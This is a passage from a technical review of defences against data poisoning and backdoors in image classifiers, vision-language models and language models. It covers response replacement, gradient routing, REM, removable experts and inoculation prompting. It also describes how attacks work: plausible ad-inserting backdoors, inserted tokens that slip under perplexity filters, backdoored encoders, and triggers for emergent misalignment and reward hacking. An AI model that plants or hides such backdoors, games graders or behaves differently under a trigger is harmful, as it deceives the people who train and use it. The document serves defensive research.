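For two of the attacks, one additional poisoned image made the difference between complete success and complete failure. The rest of the dataset contained well over a thousand poisoned images in every case, so the outcome depended on which labels were trusted early in training, when the model had learned very little. Growing the trusted set faster also added many poisoned images to it, especially with WaNet and CLB.

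A mediocre detector might be good enough to supply those 100 images, provided its misses are random. If 5% of the data is poisoned and the detector has the error rates from the confusion table, about 1.1% of the unflagged images are poisoned. A random draw of 100 unflagged images then has a 2% to 3% chance of containing four or more poisoned ones, compared with 74% for a draw from the unfiltered data.

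The starting images can also come from another dataset. With 100 clean ImageNet photographs and no clean CIFAR-10 images, a modified version of ASD kept attack success below 4% for all four attacks and clean accuracy above 92%.

### Writing a new response

A vision-language model takes an image and text and produces text, so a replacement output can't be picked from a short list of classes. A trainer who removes the caption from a flagged photograph needs a way to generate a new one.

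In *BYORn*, Sabolić, Oršić and colleagues (2026) replace the responses of flagged examples while fine-tuning a pretrained model. They observe that a poisoned response often makes little sense for its image and question. Their method uses a pretrained model to identify such responses, then has the model generate alternatives during training. The triggered image stays in the data, paired with a new response that should describe it.

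A simple way to put a number on implausibility is the average surprise per token:

$$s(x,y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the image and prompt, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, and $p_0$ gives the pretrained model's probabilities. The score $s$ is low for a caption that fits the photograph and high for an unrelated slogan. The detector flags examples whose score exceeds a threshold.

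A score like this can flag clean examples by mistake, because fine-tuning is meant to teach the model responses it would not have given before, and the most unusual of these will look implausible too. If the pretrained model wrote all the replacements in advance, it would replace some of the outputs that teach the new task with the kind of response it already gave. Generating the replacements during training should reduce this problem, since the model will have learned some of the task by the time it writes them.

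*BYORn* reports that its method consistently lowers attack success while preserving clean-task performance, including against attacks designed to get around it. The paper tests the method on captioning photographs, describing the differences between two images, and answering school science questions. Its clean-task performance was 88.9% accuracy on the science questions and, for captions, CIDEr scores of 90.9 on the MS-COCO dataset and 62 on Flickr30k. CIDEr measures overlap with captions written by people.

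The method also has a theoretical justification. Training follows the gradient of an estimated upper bound on the model's average loss on clean data. This gives some assurance about ordinary performance, but less about the backdoor if the clean data contains no triggers, because a backdoored model can have a very low loss on such data.

### Corrected examples against missed ones

Replacement may have an advantage over deletion even when both use the same flags. Both remove evidence for the attacker's rule, but a corrected example also adds evidence against it by showing the model the trigger with a normal response.

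Take the 1,000 poisoned examples in the confusion table, all with the same trigger, and suppose that every replacement is a sensible response:

| Treatment | Triggered examples with the attacker's response | Triggered examples with a normal response | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Deletion | 200 | 0 | 100% |
| Replacement | 200 | 800 | 20% |

After deletion, the trigger still predicts the attacker's response perfectly. The 200 missed examples are about 0.2% of the data, and *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reported over 97% attack success at that rate. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) found that backdoors involving text mostly exceeded 90% success at 1% poison, which is the rate here before filtering.

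After replacement, four out of five examples with the trigger have a normal response. A classifier that gives its most probable answer should then ignore the trigger, as long as the missed examples resemble the corrected ones. Planting more poison would not help the attacker much. Ten times as much would leave 2,000 missed examples, enough for many backdoors to survive if the flagged examples were simply deleted, but replacement would also add 8,000 corrected ones.

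A model that samples its answers is less safe. If it learned these proportions exactly, it would give the attacker's response 20% of the time, and the chance of at least one such response in 32 attempts would be above 99.9%. The count also assumes that the model learns a general rule about the trigger. A large network might instead memorise the 200 exceptions individually, which would probably do less harm because memorised exceptions might not carry over to new inputs.

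Some evidence supports this argument when recall is low. Shuffling the labels of the images that Anti-Backdoor Learning isolated didn't stop the attack, and about nine tenths of the triggered images still had the attacker's label. This result is consistent with the count, but it doesn't show what happens when most of the poison is corrected.

DBD's ablation is an imperfect test of that case. Full DBD had an attack success rate 1 to 5.5 points lower than the variant that discarded the withheld half, but better general accuracy could explain much of this difference. The discarding variant misclassified more than a fifth of clean images. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, over 2% of images would go to the target class even without a backdoor. The share could be higher, because the target was cats, which networks often confuse with dogs. A cleaner test would be to train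 the same network twice with the same flagged examples, deleting them in one run and correcting them in the other, and to repeat this at several levels of recall.

### Plausible attacks and poisoned replacements

Correcting labels does not help against clean-label poison, because the attacker's label is already the correct one. DBD and ASD still did well against the label-consistent attack. DBD probably did so because it learns features without labels, and the heavy cropping and recolouring used in that training damage the trigger.

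Attackers of vision-language models can write malicious responses that look reasonable. In *Phantasia*, Tran and Nguyen note that most existing attacks on these models produce fixed, easily recognised text, and propose responses that adapt to the context instead. *Hidden Ads*, by Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), goes further by using no artificial trigger. The attack makes a model insert advertisements when, for example, a user uploads a picture of food and asks for a recommendation, a request that naming a restaurant would plausibly answer.

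An attacker can also hide the target text inside a good answer. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes two attacks, TrojVLM and VLOOD, that insert it into otherwise faithful descriptions of an image. Suppose a caption has 40 ordinary tokens with an average surprise of 2 and eight inserted tokens with an average of 8. The whole caption scores 3, so a threshold of 4 would miss it, although it would catch the eight tokens on their own. Scoring short stretches of text separately might help, but it would also raise more false alarms on names and technical terms. Both attacks also use special training losses, which an attacker who only supplies data could not impose.

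The other weak point is the model that writes the replacements. If it reproduces the attacker's response for a share $e$ of the caught examples, the attacker's share of all triggered examples becomes

$$(1-r)+re$$

where $r$ is recall. With 80% recall and $e = 10\%$, that is 28%. Once $e$ passes 37.5%, most triggered examples teach the backdoor again, and at 100% the replacements have undone the detector's work completely.

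This could happen if the model learns the backdoor early in fine-tuning from poisoned examples the detector missed, or if it had a backdoor from the start. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks in which models inherit a backdoor from the compromised pretrained encoder they are built on. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) presents BadVision, which backdoors the image encoders that vision-language models reuse. It can make a model write fluent, free-form descriptions of things that are not in the picture.

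If the model that flags examples and replaces their outputs has a backdoor that the trigger in the training data also activates, detection and correction can fail together. The model rates the attacker's response as plausible, so it flags fewer of the poisoned examples, and it may write the same response for those it does flag. A second model from an unrelated source could check the responses, but only if the same attacker hasn't compromised it too.

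## Confining the backdoor to parameters that are later removed

A trainer can also leave the flagged examples unchanged, including the attacker's output, and control which parameters learn from them. The trainer sets aside a small part of the network, lets flagged examples change only that part, and deletes it before deployment. By itself, this would achieve no more than deleting the flagged examples, because poison the detector missed would still train the rest of the network.

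*Absorption* is the reason to expect more. Once the reserved part has learned to produce the attacker's output when the trigger appears, it also does so on the poisoned examples that the detector missed. The network then already fits those examples, so the other parameters learn little from them. Deleting the reserved part should therefore remove much of the behavior that the network would otherwise have learned from the missed examples.

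### Masking the gradients

Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which starts from the loss and works backwards to find how much each unit contributed to it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, put an adjustable factor $\alpha$ on each connection along the way. For training example $z_i$ and a unit $v$ that feeds into units $u$, the modified derivative is

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u\,\in\,\text{child}(v)} \alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}$$

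If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. Where $\alpha$ is 0, no gradient from example $i$ passes along that connection. The factors can differ between examples, so the trainer can let flagged examples update only one region while the other examples update the whole network. The factors affect only the backward pass, so a flagged example still runs through the whole network in the forward pass.

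A toy calculation shows why that matters. Suppose the trigger adds $u$ to the score of the attacker's output through the reserved part and $w$ through the main part. Every poisoned example pushes in proportion to the remaining error, which depends on the total $u+w$. All the poison pushes $u$ up, but only the missed poison pushes $w$ up. If the two parts learn equally fast and recall is $r$, then $w$ is always $(1-r)$ times $u$, and the share of the trigger's effect that survives deletion of the reserved part is

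$$\frac{w}{u+w} = \frac{1-r}{2-r}$$

That is about 17% at 80% recall, 33% at 50%, and 47% at 10%. If the trainer had deleted the flagged examples instead, $w$ would have grown until it carried the whole effect, whatever the recall. A weakened trigger may no longer outweigh the evidence for the correct answer. Real networks are more complicated than this, and a reserved part that learns more slowly than the main part would absorb less.

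The trigger-only model of Liu and colleagues works on the same principle, since it also fits the poison first and leaves the main model little to learn from it. The difference is that its limited capacity determines what it learns, whereas here the detector's flags determine what the disposable parameters learn.

### Evidence that absorption happens

Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 28 million parameters on simple children's stories. Stories that mention trees, forests or woodlands made up a fifth of the data, and they tried to remove the model's ability to predict them. They flagged some of these forest stories, varying the share, and treated the rest as ordinary data. They added neurons to some layers and steered what the model learned from flagged stories into those neurons. After training, they deleted the added neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories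 to repair the damage.

Whenever some forest stories went unflagged, routing raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did. This advantage remained after retraining on 64 forest stories, which tested how easily the ability came back. When every forest story was flagged, filtering was the most resistant to retraining. But routing also raised the loss on ordinary stories, and this increase grew with the amount of data routed.

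DEMix, a comparison method in the same experiment, also had a compartment for flagged stories, but each story ran only through the compartment it was assigned to. Deleting the forest compartment raised the loss on forest stories only when every forest story had been flagged. Unflagged forest stories never ran through that compartment, so the ordinary compartment had to learn them from scratch. Absorption therefore requires missed examples to run through the separate compartment during training, so that it can reduce their error.

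Absorption can also extend to material that was not flagged. In a model with 303 million parameters, the researchers routed the word "California" to one dimension of the model's internal features. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas", "Sacramento" and "Los", none of which they had routed.

The experiment with the fewest labels uses reinforcement learning. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid that contains a diamond and a ghost, and the developers want it to go to the diamond. They can tell which one it reached only if that square is under oversight, and the agent can see whether it is. The agent's network contains a diamond module, a ghost module and a gate that mixes them. After an episode that ends under oversight, the developers update only the module for the square reached, and train the gate to select that module. All other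 episodes train the whole network normally. At test time the developers use the diamond module.

With 1% oversight, this agent did better than the alternatives, and with 5% it matched their performance with six times as much oversight. Training only on the overseen episodes never produced a competent agent. Training on all episodes, with a penalty for reaching a ghost under oversight, produced an agent that avoided ghosts under oversight and walked to nearby ones otherwise. This is the closest thing in the paper to a backdoor, because the bad behaviour depends on a feature of the input. But the task suits the method unusually well, because each module can steer the agent by itself. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that a network won't generally behave coherently after losing a module.

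The results were less clean in their largest test, which used a model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 words connected with virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the neurons had evidently taken on much that the model needed for other text. After 32 steps of repair on web text and a little retraining on two biology documents, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology text and 0.03 higher on web text. The increase on biology text was nearly as large when the 20 routed words were excluded from the loss, so the neurons had also absorbed related material.

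### Selective Gradient Masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed Selective Gradient Masking, a version designed to do less of this damage. It reserves some attention heads and some of the hidden neurons in every layer, and sorts the training data into three groups instead of two.

| Training examples | Parts that compute the answer | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
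| Confidently flagged | Whole network | Reserved part only |
| Confidently clean | Main part only | Main part only |
| Everything else | Whole network | Both |

For flagged examples, the method computes all the gradients normally and then sets those of the main weights to zero. The earlier method blocked the signal at the neurons' outputs, which distorted the gradients of the weights allowed to learn and still let flagged examples change some of the main weights. The second row of the table is meant to protect ordinary performance by forcing the main part to work without the reserved part. Absorption depends on the third row, where missed examples run through the reserved part.

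The method removes knowledge, and Shilov and colleagues did not test it on backdoors. Their results apply to backdoors only to the extent that a backdoor behaves like knowledge of a language or a school subject.

Their first experiment used a model with 64 million parameters and children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. The reserved part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden neurons in each layer. The researchers deliberately left some of the Spanish unflagged. Even a small amount of missed Spanish made the filtered model much better at predicting Spanish, while the masked model improved more slowly as the missed amount grew. When 1% of the Spanish was unflagged, the masked model was almost as bad at Spanish as a model trained with a perfect filter. Its English was worse than with filtering, roughly as if filtered training had stopped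 four fifths of the way through.

They also measured how much the model still learned from the unflagged Spanish. They first trained ordinary models on all the English plus varying amounts of Spanish and recorded the Spanish loss for each amount. Then they found the amount that gave the same loss as a masked model. *Leakage* is that amount divided by the amount of Spanish that went unflagged. Under filtering, it is 100% by definition. With 20% of the Spanish unflagged, the masked model was trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking, but did no better at Spanish than an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Leakage was therefore about 0.7%, and it stayed between 0.5% and 2% as long as no more than 40% of the Spanish was unflagged.

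Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, at every level of missed data, although the reserved part stayed the same size. If the trend continued, larger models would tolerate worse detectors. That would help against poisoning, because the number of documents an attacker needs hardly changes with model size. But these models are tiny by current standards, and eightfold is a small range to extrapolate from.

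For a rough idea of what such leakage would mean for an attacker, recall that getting $n$ examples past a filter with recall $R$ means planting $n/(1-R)$. If each missed example counts only as a fraction $\lambda$ of an example, the number becomes

$$m = \frac{n}{\lambda(1-R)}$$

With $n = 250$ and 80% recall, filtering requires the attacker to plant 1,250 documents. With 0.7% leakage, the requirement would be about 180,000.

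That figure is probably too optimistic. The reserved part learned Spanish from hundreds of millions of flagged tokens, whereas a detector might flag only a few hundred poisoned documents. The main part also needs very few examples to learn a backdoor, so it could learn the trigger before the reserved part is good enough to absorb it. But a trigger and its response are much simpler than a language, so the reserved part should also need fewer examples. Only an experiment with real poison could show which effect is larger.

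To check the mechanism, Shilov and colleagues measured which weights new, unflagged text would change in a masked model trained with perfect labels. Spanish text would mostly change the reserved weights and English text the main weights, as expected if absorption occurs. However, the updates to the main weights were similar in size for both languages, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. They suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

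### Biology in Wikipedia

In the bilingual experiment, the researchers chose at random which Spanish text to leave unflagged. Their second experiment had more natural errors. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and flagged the articles that Wikipedia's topic classifier labeled as biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Each flag applied to a whole article, so biology inside an article about medicine or the environment went unflagged.

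They compared masking with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model, so it learned less biology from the articles on neighbouring subjects than the weakly filtered model did. On those subjects, it was better than the strictly filtered model and worse than the weakly filtered one. Masking lowered performance on general knowledge about as much as cutting the training compute by 5%.

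Retraining the models on biology tests whether the knowledge was really gone. The masked model needed 350 steps to catch up with a model trained on everything, the same number as the strictly filtered model. The weakly filtered model needed 325. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method applied after training that scrambles the model's internal response to unwanted text, needed only 50. The masked model therefore retained about as little biology knowledge as a model never trained on the flagged articles, which suggests that the unflagged material left little of that knowledge in the main part.

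### REM and the regularity of poison

In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) tested real poison in image classifiers. Their method repairs a finished model. They sort corrupted data along two dimensions. The first is the *discovery rate*, or recall, which is the share of the corrupted data that the defender knows about. The second is *statistical regularity*, which is how much the corrupted examples have in common.

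One way to measure regularity is the consistency score, which asks how often a model gives example $x$ its label $y$ after training on other corrupted examples but not on this one:

$$C(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{D^n}\big[P\big(f(x; D^n\setminus\{(x,y)\}) = y\big)\big]$$

Here $D^n$ is a random set of $n$ corrupted examples. Random wrong labels score low because no other example helps to predict them. Poisoned examples all follow the same rule, so training on one helps to predict the others, and they score high. Examples with the labels of two classes swapped score in between.

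A few unflagged images do little harm if the corruption is random, but a few unflagged backdoor images can restore the whole backdoor. This is why retraining on partly cleaned data fails abruptly against backdoors.

Regularity also determines whether a reserved part can work without a detector. In *example-tied dropout*, every training image passes through all the ordinary neurons and its own random selection of reserved ones, and the trainer removes the reserved neurons at the end. The network tends to memorize random wrong labels in the reserved neurons, because each label concerns a single image. Schoepf and colleagues found that removing these neurons had almost no effect on a poison trigger. The network learns a trigger shared by a thousand images in the ordinary neurons, as it does other useful features, such as the shape of a stop sign.

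REM therefore uses the flags to give the poison a channel of its own:

1. It adds new, randomly initialised neurons to the trained network.
2. It trains the original part away from the false labels, using only the flagged images, until it gives those labels to fewer than 20% of them.
3. It trains the enlarged network on all the data, false labels included. All flagged images pass through the same selection of new neurons, and every other image gets a random selection. Meanwhile the method keeps pushing the original part away from the false labels on flagged images.
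4. After repeating the second and third steps for several passes, it deletes the new neurons.

In one test, the trigger redirected images to a fixed class, and the defender knew half of the poison. The original part gave the attacker's label to 99% of the poisoned images at the start and to about 10% after five passes, roughly the rate expected from a perfect repair with ten classes.

The team varied the discovery rate from 10% to 100% and reported that REM, unlike the other methods, never failed suddenly. The averages below cover all ten discovery rates and all three kinds of corruption, with 1,000 corrupted CIFAR-10 images in each experiment.

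| Method | Corrupted images given their true label | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Retraining without the known corrupted images | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Training away from the known false labels only | 64.8% | 87.6% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

(Potion, which did well against fixed triggers in earlier tests, scored only 49% here because it ruins the model when the corruption is random.)

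It is less clear how much of this comes from redirection. When the team replaced redirection with ordinary fine-tuning on the unflagged data but still pushed the original part away from the false labels, the average fell from 81.2% to 77.3%. The difference is small and somewhat uncertain, since the standard errors are about two points. The difference could be larger for triggers alone, because the average also includes random wrong labels, where a shared channel should help less.

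A missed poisoned image can also use only part of the channel. Each image uses a fifth of the new neurons. A missed image's fifth is chosen at random, so on average only a fifth of those neurons are among the ones the flagged images use. A variant given the full list of corrupted images, which could send them all through the channel, did somewhat better. Schoepf and colleagues suggest replacing the all-or-nothing selections with softer ones, so that undetected poison can also move into the channel.

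Two choices in the experiments probably favoured REM. The trigger was a fixed patch, the kind of trigger that unlearning methods handle most easily, and the original part had only half the capacity of the usual network. With a full-sized original part, REM's average fell to 65%, a much weaker result but still ahead of the other methods. A larger original part has more room to store the corruption itself.

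### Removable experts in large models

Researchers have now applied the same idea to much larger language models, though again to remove knowledge rather than backdoors. Many of these models use a *mixture of experts*, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces REX, a method that adds new experts to a finished model, moves hazardous knowledge into them and removes them before release.

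REX creates the new experts by copying the existing experts that activate more often on hazardous text than on general text, and it weakens the originals. It then continues training. Hazardous text updates only the new experts and the routers, while general text updates only the original experts and the routers. Extra loss terms train the routers to send hazardous text to the new experts and to keep general text away from them.

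On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the new experts lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology by 48 points and changed accuracy on a broad knowledge test by less than three. Further fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of standard data raised the biology score only from 32% to 43%. After the best of nine unlearning methods, the same fine-tuning raised it from 44% back to 78%. Removing part of the model seems to last better than adjusting weights that stay in it.

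REX is not designed to handle labelling errors, however. It labels all training text as either hazardous or general and switches the new experts off when training on general text. A hazardous document mislabelled as general would therefore train the original experts, much as the missed forest stories did with DEMix. After removing the new experts, Jin and colleagues apply a small amount of RMU to remove remaining hazardous knowledge, which might include some of what the model learned from mislabelled documents. A developer using removable experts against poison with an unreliable detector would do better to leave them switched on for most unflagged data, as Selective Gradient Masking does with its reserved neurons.

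### What the missed poison has to share

Absorption only helps if the reserved part already produces roughly the right output on a missed example. In the toy calculation, all the poison has the same trigger. If the missed examples use a trigger that no flagged example contains, the reserved part won't have learned it already. Both parts then learn the trigger together, and if they learn at equal speeds, half of its effect remains after the reserved part is removed. If the reserved part is as small as in the bilingual experiment, about 3% of the heads and hidden neurons, nearly all of the effect would probably remain.

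In most of the evidence, the missed examples closely resemble the flagged ones. The unflagged Spanish text and the unflagged forest stories were each a random sample of their category. But a detector usually misses the examples that don't look like the poison it knows, and these are also the least likely to use the same features as the flagged examples. The Wikipedia experiment is more encouraging because the missed biology was in different kinds of article from the flagged biology, although it was still biology.

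Two backdoors might also share the step that produces the response but not the step that recognises the trigger. Suppose the flagged poison trains the network to write gibberish when it sees one random string, and the missed poison does the same with another string. If the network learns a single way of writing gibberish and keeps it in the reserved part, deleting that part could disable both triggers. This would not work for an image backdoor that outputs "cat", because the main part needs to be able to output "cat" anyway.

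*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) investigates how often separate backdoors overlap in this way. It trains language models with eight backdoors, each with its own three-word trigger, and removes one at a time to see how the others change. Some of the eight have related effects, such as switching to French and switching to German. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a defence that relies on overlap. The defender installs a backdoor of their own and then removes it to weaken an unknown one.

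Poison can also share too many features with clean data. Schoepf and colleagues argue that a trained network won't move general knowledge into new neurons if its existing ones already handle it, because reusing those is easier. The same argument applies to a backdoor built from ordinary features, such as a picture of food together with a request for a recommendation. The main part of the network already recognises both, so it needs to learn very little to complete the backdoor, and the reserved part has only a small advantage in learning it.

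### What false alarms cost

Clean examples that the detector flags by mistake also train only the reserved part, so the model loses what it learned from them when the trainer deletes that part. This can harm the model more than deleting the examples would, because the reserved part can absorb useful features as well as harmful ones.

TraceGuard's filter wrongly flagged 41% of the clean examples from one source. If a trainer deletes those examples, the model can still learn the source's content from the other 59%. If the trainer routes them instead, the reserved part learns to handle that source and leaves less error for the main part to learn from. By the toy formula, with 0.41 in place of recall, only about 37% of the effect would end up in the main part, so routing would weaken useful knowledge in the same way that it weakens missed poison.

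A detector can realistically raise many false alarms. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of its target but has a precision of only 44%. In the confusion table, where precision is 14%, the reserved parameters would learn mostly from clean examples.

Selective Gradient Masking remedies this by training the main part alone on data that the trainer is confident is clean. The two experiments used 25% of the English text and 10% of the non-biology text this way. The remedy is risky when there is an attacker, because a poisoned example in the trusted group trains the main part while the reserved part is switched off and can't absorb its effect. If the trusted group were a random 10% of the unflagged examples in the confusion table, it would contain about 9,400 examples, about 20 of them poisoned. Souly and colleagues found that 20 poisoned examples could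 be enough to backdoor GPT-3.5-turbo at the highest learning rate they tried. Choosing the examples that the detector scores as least suspicious, or using a smaller set from a trusted source, would be safer.

Repairing the model after deletion carries a similar risk. The main part often needs some fine-tuning because it relied on neurons that were deleted. But with the reserved part gone, any poison the detector missed in the fine-tuning data can train the backdoor into the main part. The repairs in the routing experiments were short, which limits this risk, and a trainer with a small set of verified clean data could use that instead. REM does its repairs before deleting the new neurons, while they can still absorb the backdoor.

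## Prompts and triggers that the defender adds during training

A reserved part of the network absorbs a backdoor by producing the attacker's output, which leaves the rest of the network little to learn. An instruction in the training prompt can do something similar. If it already asks for the unwanted behaviour, the model can fit the training example by following the instruction, so training puts less pressure on it to learn the behaviour without the instruction. The trainer leaves the instruction out at deployment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) named the technique in *Inoculation Prompting*.

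The simplest demonstration used school maths problems with the answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. After fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 also answered unrelated requests in Spanish and in capitals. When every training example also had the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered unrelated requests in English, though still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered without the capitals, though still often in Spanish.

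The arithmetic is the same as for the product of experts. If a Spanish word has a probability of 1% without the instruction and 90% with it, adding the instruction shrinks the gradient on that word's logit from 0.99 to 0.10 in magnitude.

The model must already understand the instruction for this to work. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B to speak German as "Alice" and Spanish as "Bob". They then fine-tuned it on German answers, all under the prompt "You are Alice". It kept speaking Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the same fine-tuning made it speak German as Bob too.

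### A prompt that describes the backdoor

The same paper includes an experiment with a real trigger. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model hostile or deceptive in general, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a fixed trigger string in the user's request, and 6,000 examples of secure code without the string. The model gave misaligned answers to general questions when the trigger was present, and aligned answers otherwise.

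They then added a system prompt to the training data and tested without it. They compared five prompts:

| What the prompt tells the model | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|
| It is malicious, but only when the exact trigger string appears | Greatly weakened |
| It is malicious, but only when "an unusual token" appears | Greatly weakened |
| It has some unusual behaviour, but only when an unusual token appears | Greatly weakened |
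| It is malicious | Much less effect |
| It is being fine-tuned to have an unusual behaviour | Much less effect |

The prompts that mention only "an unusual token" suit a defender with a poor detector, because they don't contain the trigger and the defender can use them without knowing which examples are poisoned. One of them doesn't name the behaviour either. These prompts also fit the clean examples, since a model told to misbehave only after an unusual token should answer normally without one. A prompt that simply calls the model malicious contradicts the clean examples, which are half of the training data.

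*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* warns that changing the prompt between training and testing can by itself make a behaviour disappear, because the model has tied the behaviour to its training prompt. This is a fair concern about many inoculation results, but the prompt change can't easily explain this one, because all five prompts were present in training and absent in testing, yet only the three that described a backdoor worked well.

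The experiment is still some way from a realistic attack. Half of the data was poisoned, and the trigger was an unusual string, which matched the description. That description would be false for the ordinary file paths that Hu and colleagues used, and it's unclear what a defender should write instead. Anthropic says a limit of a parallel version of the technique is that the defender must know the unwanted behaviour in advance. It also reports that training for more epochs sometimes weakened the effect.

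The experiment counted misaligned answers to general questions, whereas an attacker might only want the insecure code. In separate tests without a trigger, inoculation against malice prevented most of the general misalignment, but the models still wrote highly insecure code. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the prompt targeted the broad behaviour. However, a defender whose prompt describes the wrong behaviour could get a reassuring test result while the backdoor remains.

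### What brings the behaviour back

Inoculation makes a behaviour conditional on the prompt, so the model can still produce it. Tan and colleagues easily got misaligned answers from their inoculated models by telling the models at test time that they were evil. More surprisingly, the prompt "You write secure code" also brought back some of the misalignment.

A prompt's wording only partly predicts whether it will bring the misbehaviour back. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, the prompts most likely to do so put the model into an internal state similar to the one the inoculation prompt produced. An experiment described in a forum post, *Inoculation prompting hides misalignment*, used the irrelevant sentence "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all." as the training prompt. Four other sentences that were not used in training later triggered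 the misbehaviour just as strongly. Before this training, the model gave no misaligned answers to any of the four.

A defender who inoculates against a backdoor may therefore replace the attacker's trigger with a less predictable set of triggers. That can still be worthwhile if users can't write the system prompt and the attacker doesn't know what the defender wrote.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

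Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a prompt given only to the examples a detector flags can itself become a trigger.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, in which an assistant games the stated grading criterion instead of doing the task well. They paired these examples with an inoculation prompt in which the only stated goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks, paired with an ordinary assistant prompt. Each training set had 970 examples, and the researchers varied the proportion that were poisoned.

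When all 970 examples were poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When only 194 (20%) were poisoned and the rest were clean, the rate was higher, at 15.7%. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* summarizes these results and rounds the two rates after fine-tuning to 7% and 16%. In the mixed case, the rate was only 4.5% under the ordinary assistant prompt, but 9.5% under a similar prompt that the model had never seen in training and that didn't describe reward hacking.

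These are the highest rates each run reached during training, so they are somewhat higher than a typical finished model's. The comparison between training sets should still be fair because the researchers chose the figures the same way for each.

A larger effect appeared in another experiment. Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer in German, wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without that instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. No training example contained a German word, so there was no sign of the poison in the text for a detector to pick up.

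The poisoned examples need a feature that the clean ones lack. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the prompts, the rate of German answers fell to zero in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had been above 90%. The clean data also has to resemble the poison. In the reward-hacking experiment, replacing the matched clean answers with general instruction data reduced the misalignment rate from 15.7% to 9.7%, and replacing them with maths problems reduced it to 6.0%.

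The image version is the closest to an ordinary backdoor. The poisoned images were handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white corner patch and the label 7. The training data also included correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. A small network fine-tuned with 500 poisoned images classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%. Patched digits from 0 to 4 almost always became 7s with or without the extra data, so the clean digits from 0 to 4 spread an existing backdoor to other digits.

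### The regression behind it

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. Every poisoned example contains two possible causes of the unwanted trait, the training task and the trigger. Let $u$ be the share of the trait that the model attributes to the task, and $v$ the share it attributes to the trigger. With $n_p$ poisoned examples and $n_c$ clean examples of exactly the same task, fitting the model amounts to minimising

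$$n_p(1-u-v)^2 + (a+n_c)\,u^2 + c\,v^2$$

The first term penalises failing to reproduce the trait on the poisoned examples. The clean examples show the task without the trait, so they penalise $u$. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent regularisation, the general pressure to stay close to the original model. In the regression, the task is a much larger feature than the trigger, which may be a single name. Attaching the trait to the task therefore takes a smaller change, so $a$ is much smaller than $c$.

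Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$v = \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+n_c}}$$

This is the share of the trait that appears when someone uses the trigger in an ordinary conversation, away from the training task. Take $a=1$, $c=10$ and 20 poisoned examples:

| Clean examples | Attributed to the task, $u$ | Attributed to the trigger, $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
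| 99 | 0.06 | 0.63 |

With no clean examples, the model learns to associate the trait with the task, so the trait hardly appears in conversations about other things. Clean examples rule out the task as the explanation, so the model associates the trait with the trigger instead. More clean data can't raise $v$ above $1/(1+c/n_p)$, or 0.67 here, so the attacker still needs enough poison. To account for clean data that is less similar to the poison, Clarke and colleagues multiply $n_c$ by a similarity score $q$ between 0 and 1, so clean data has no effect when $q=0$.

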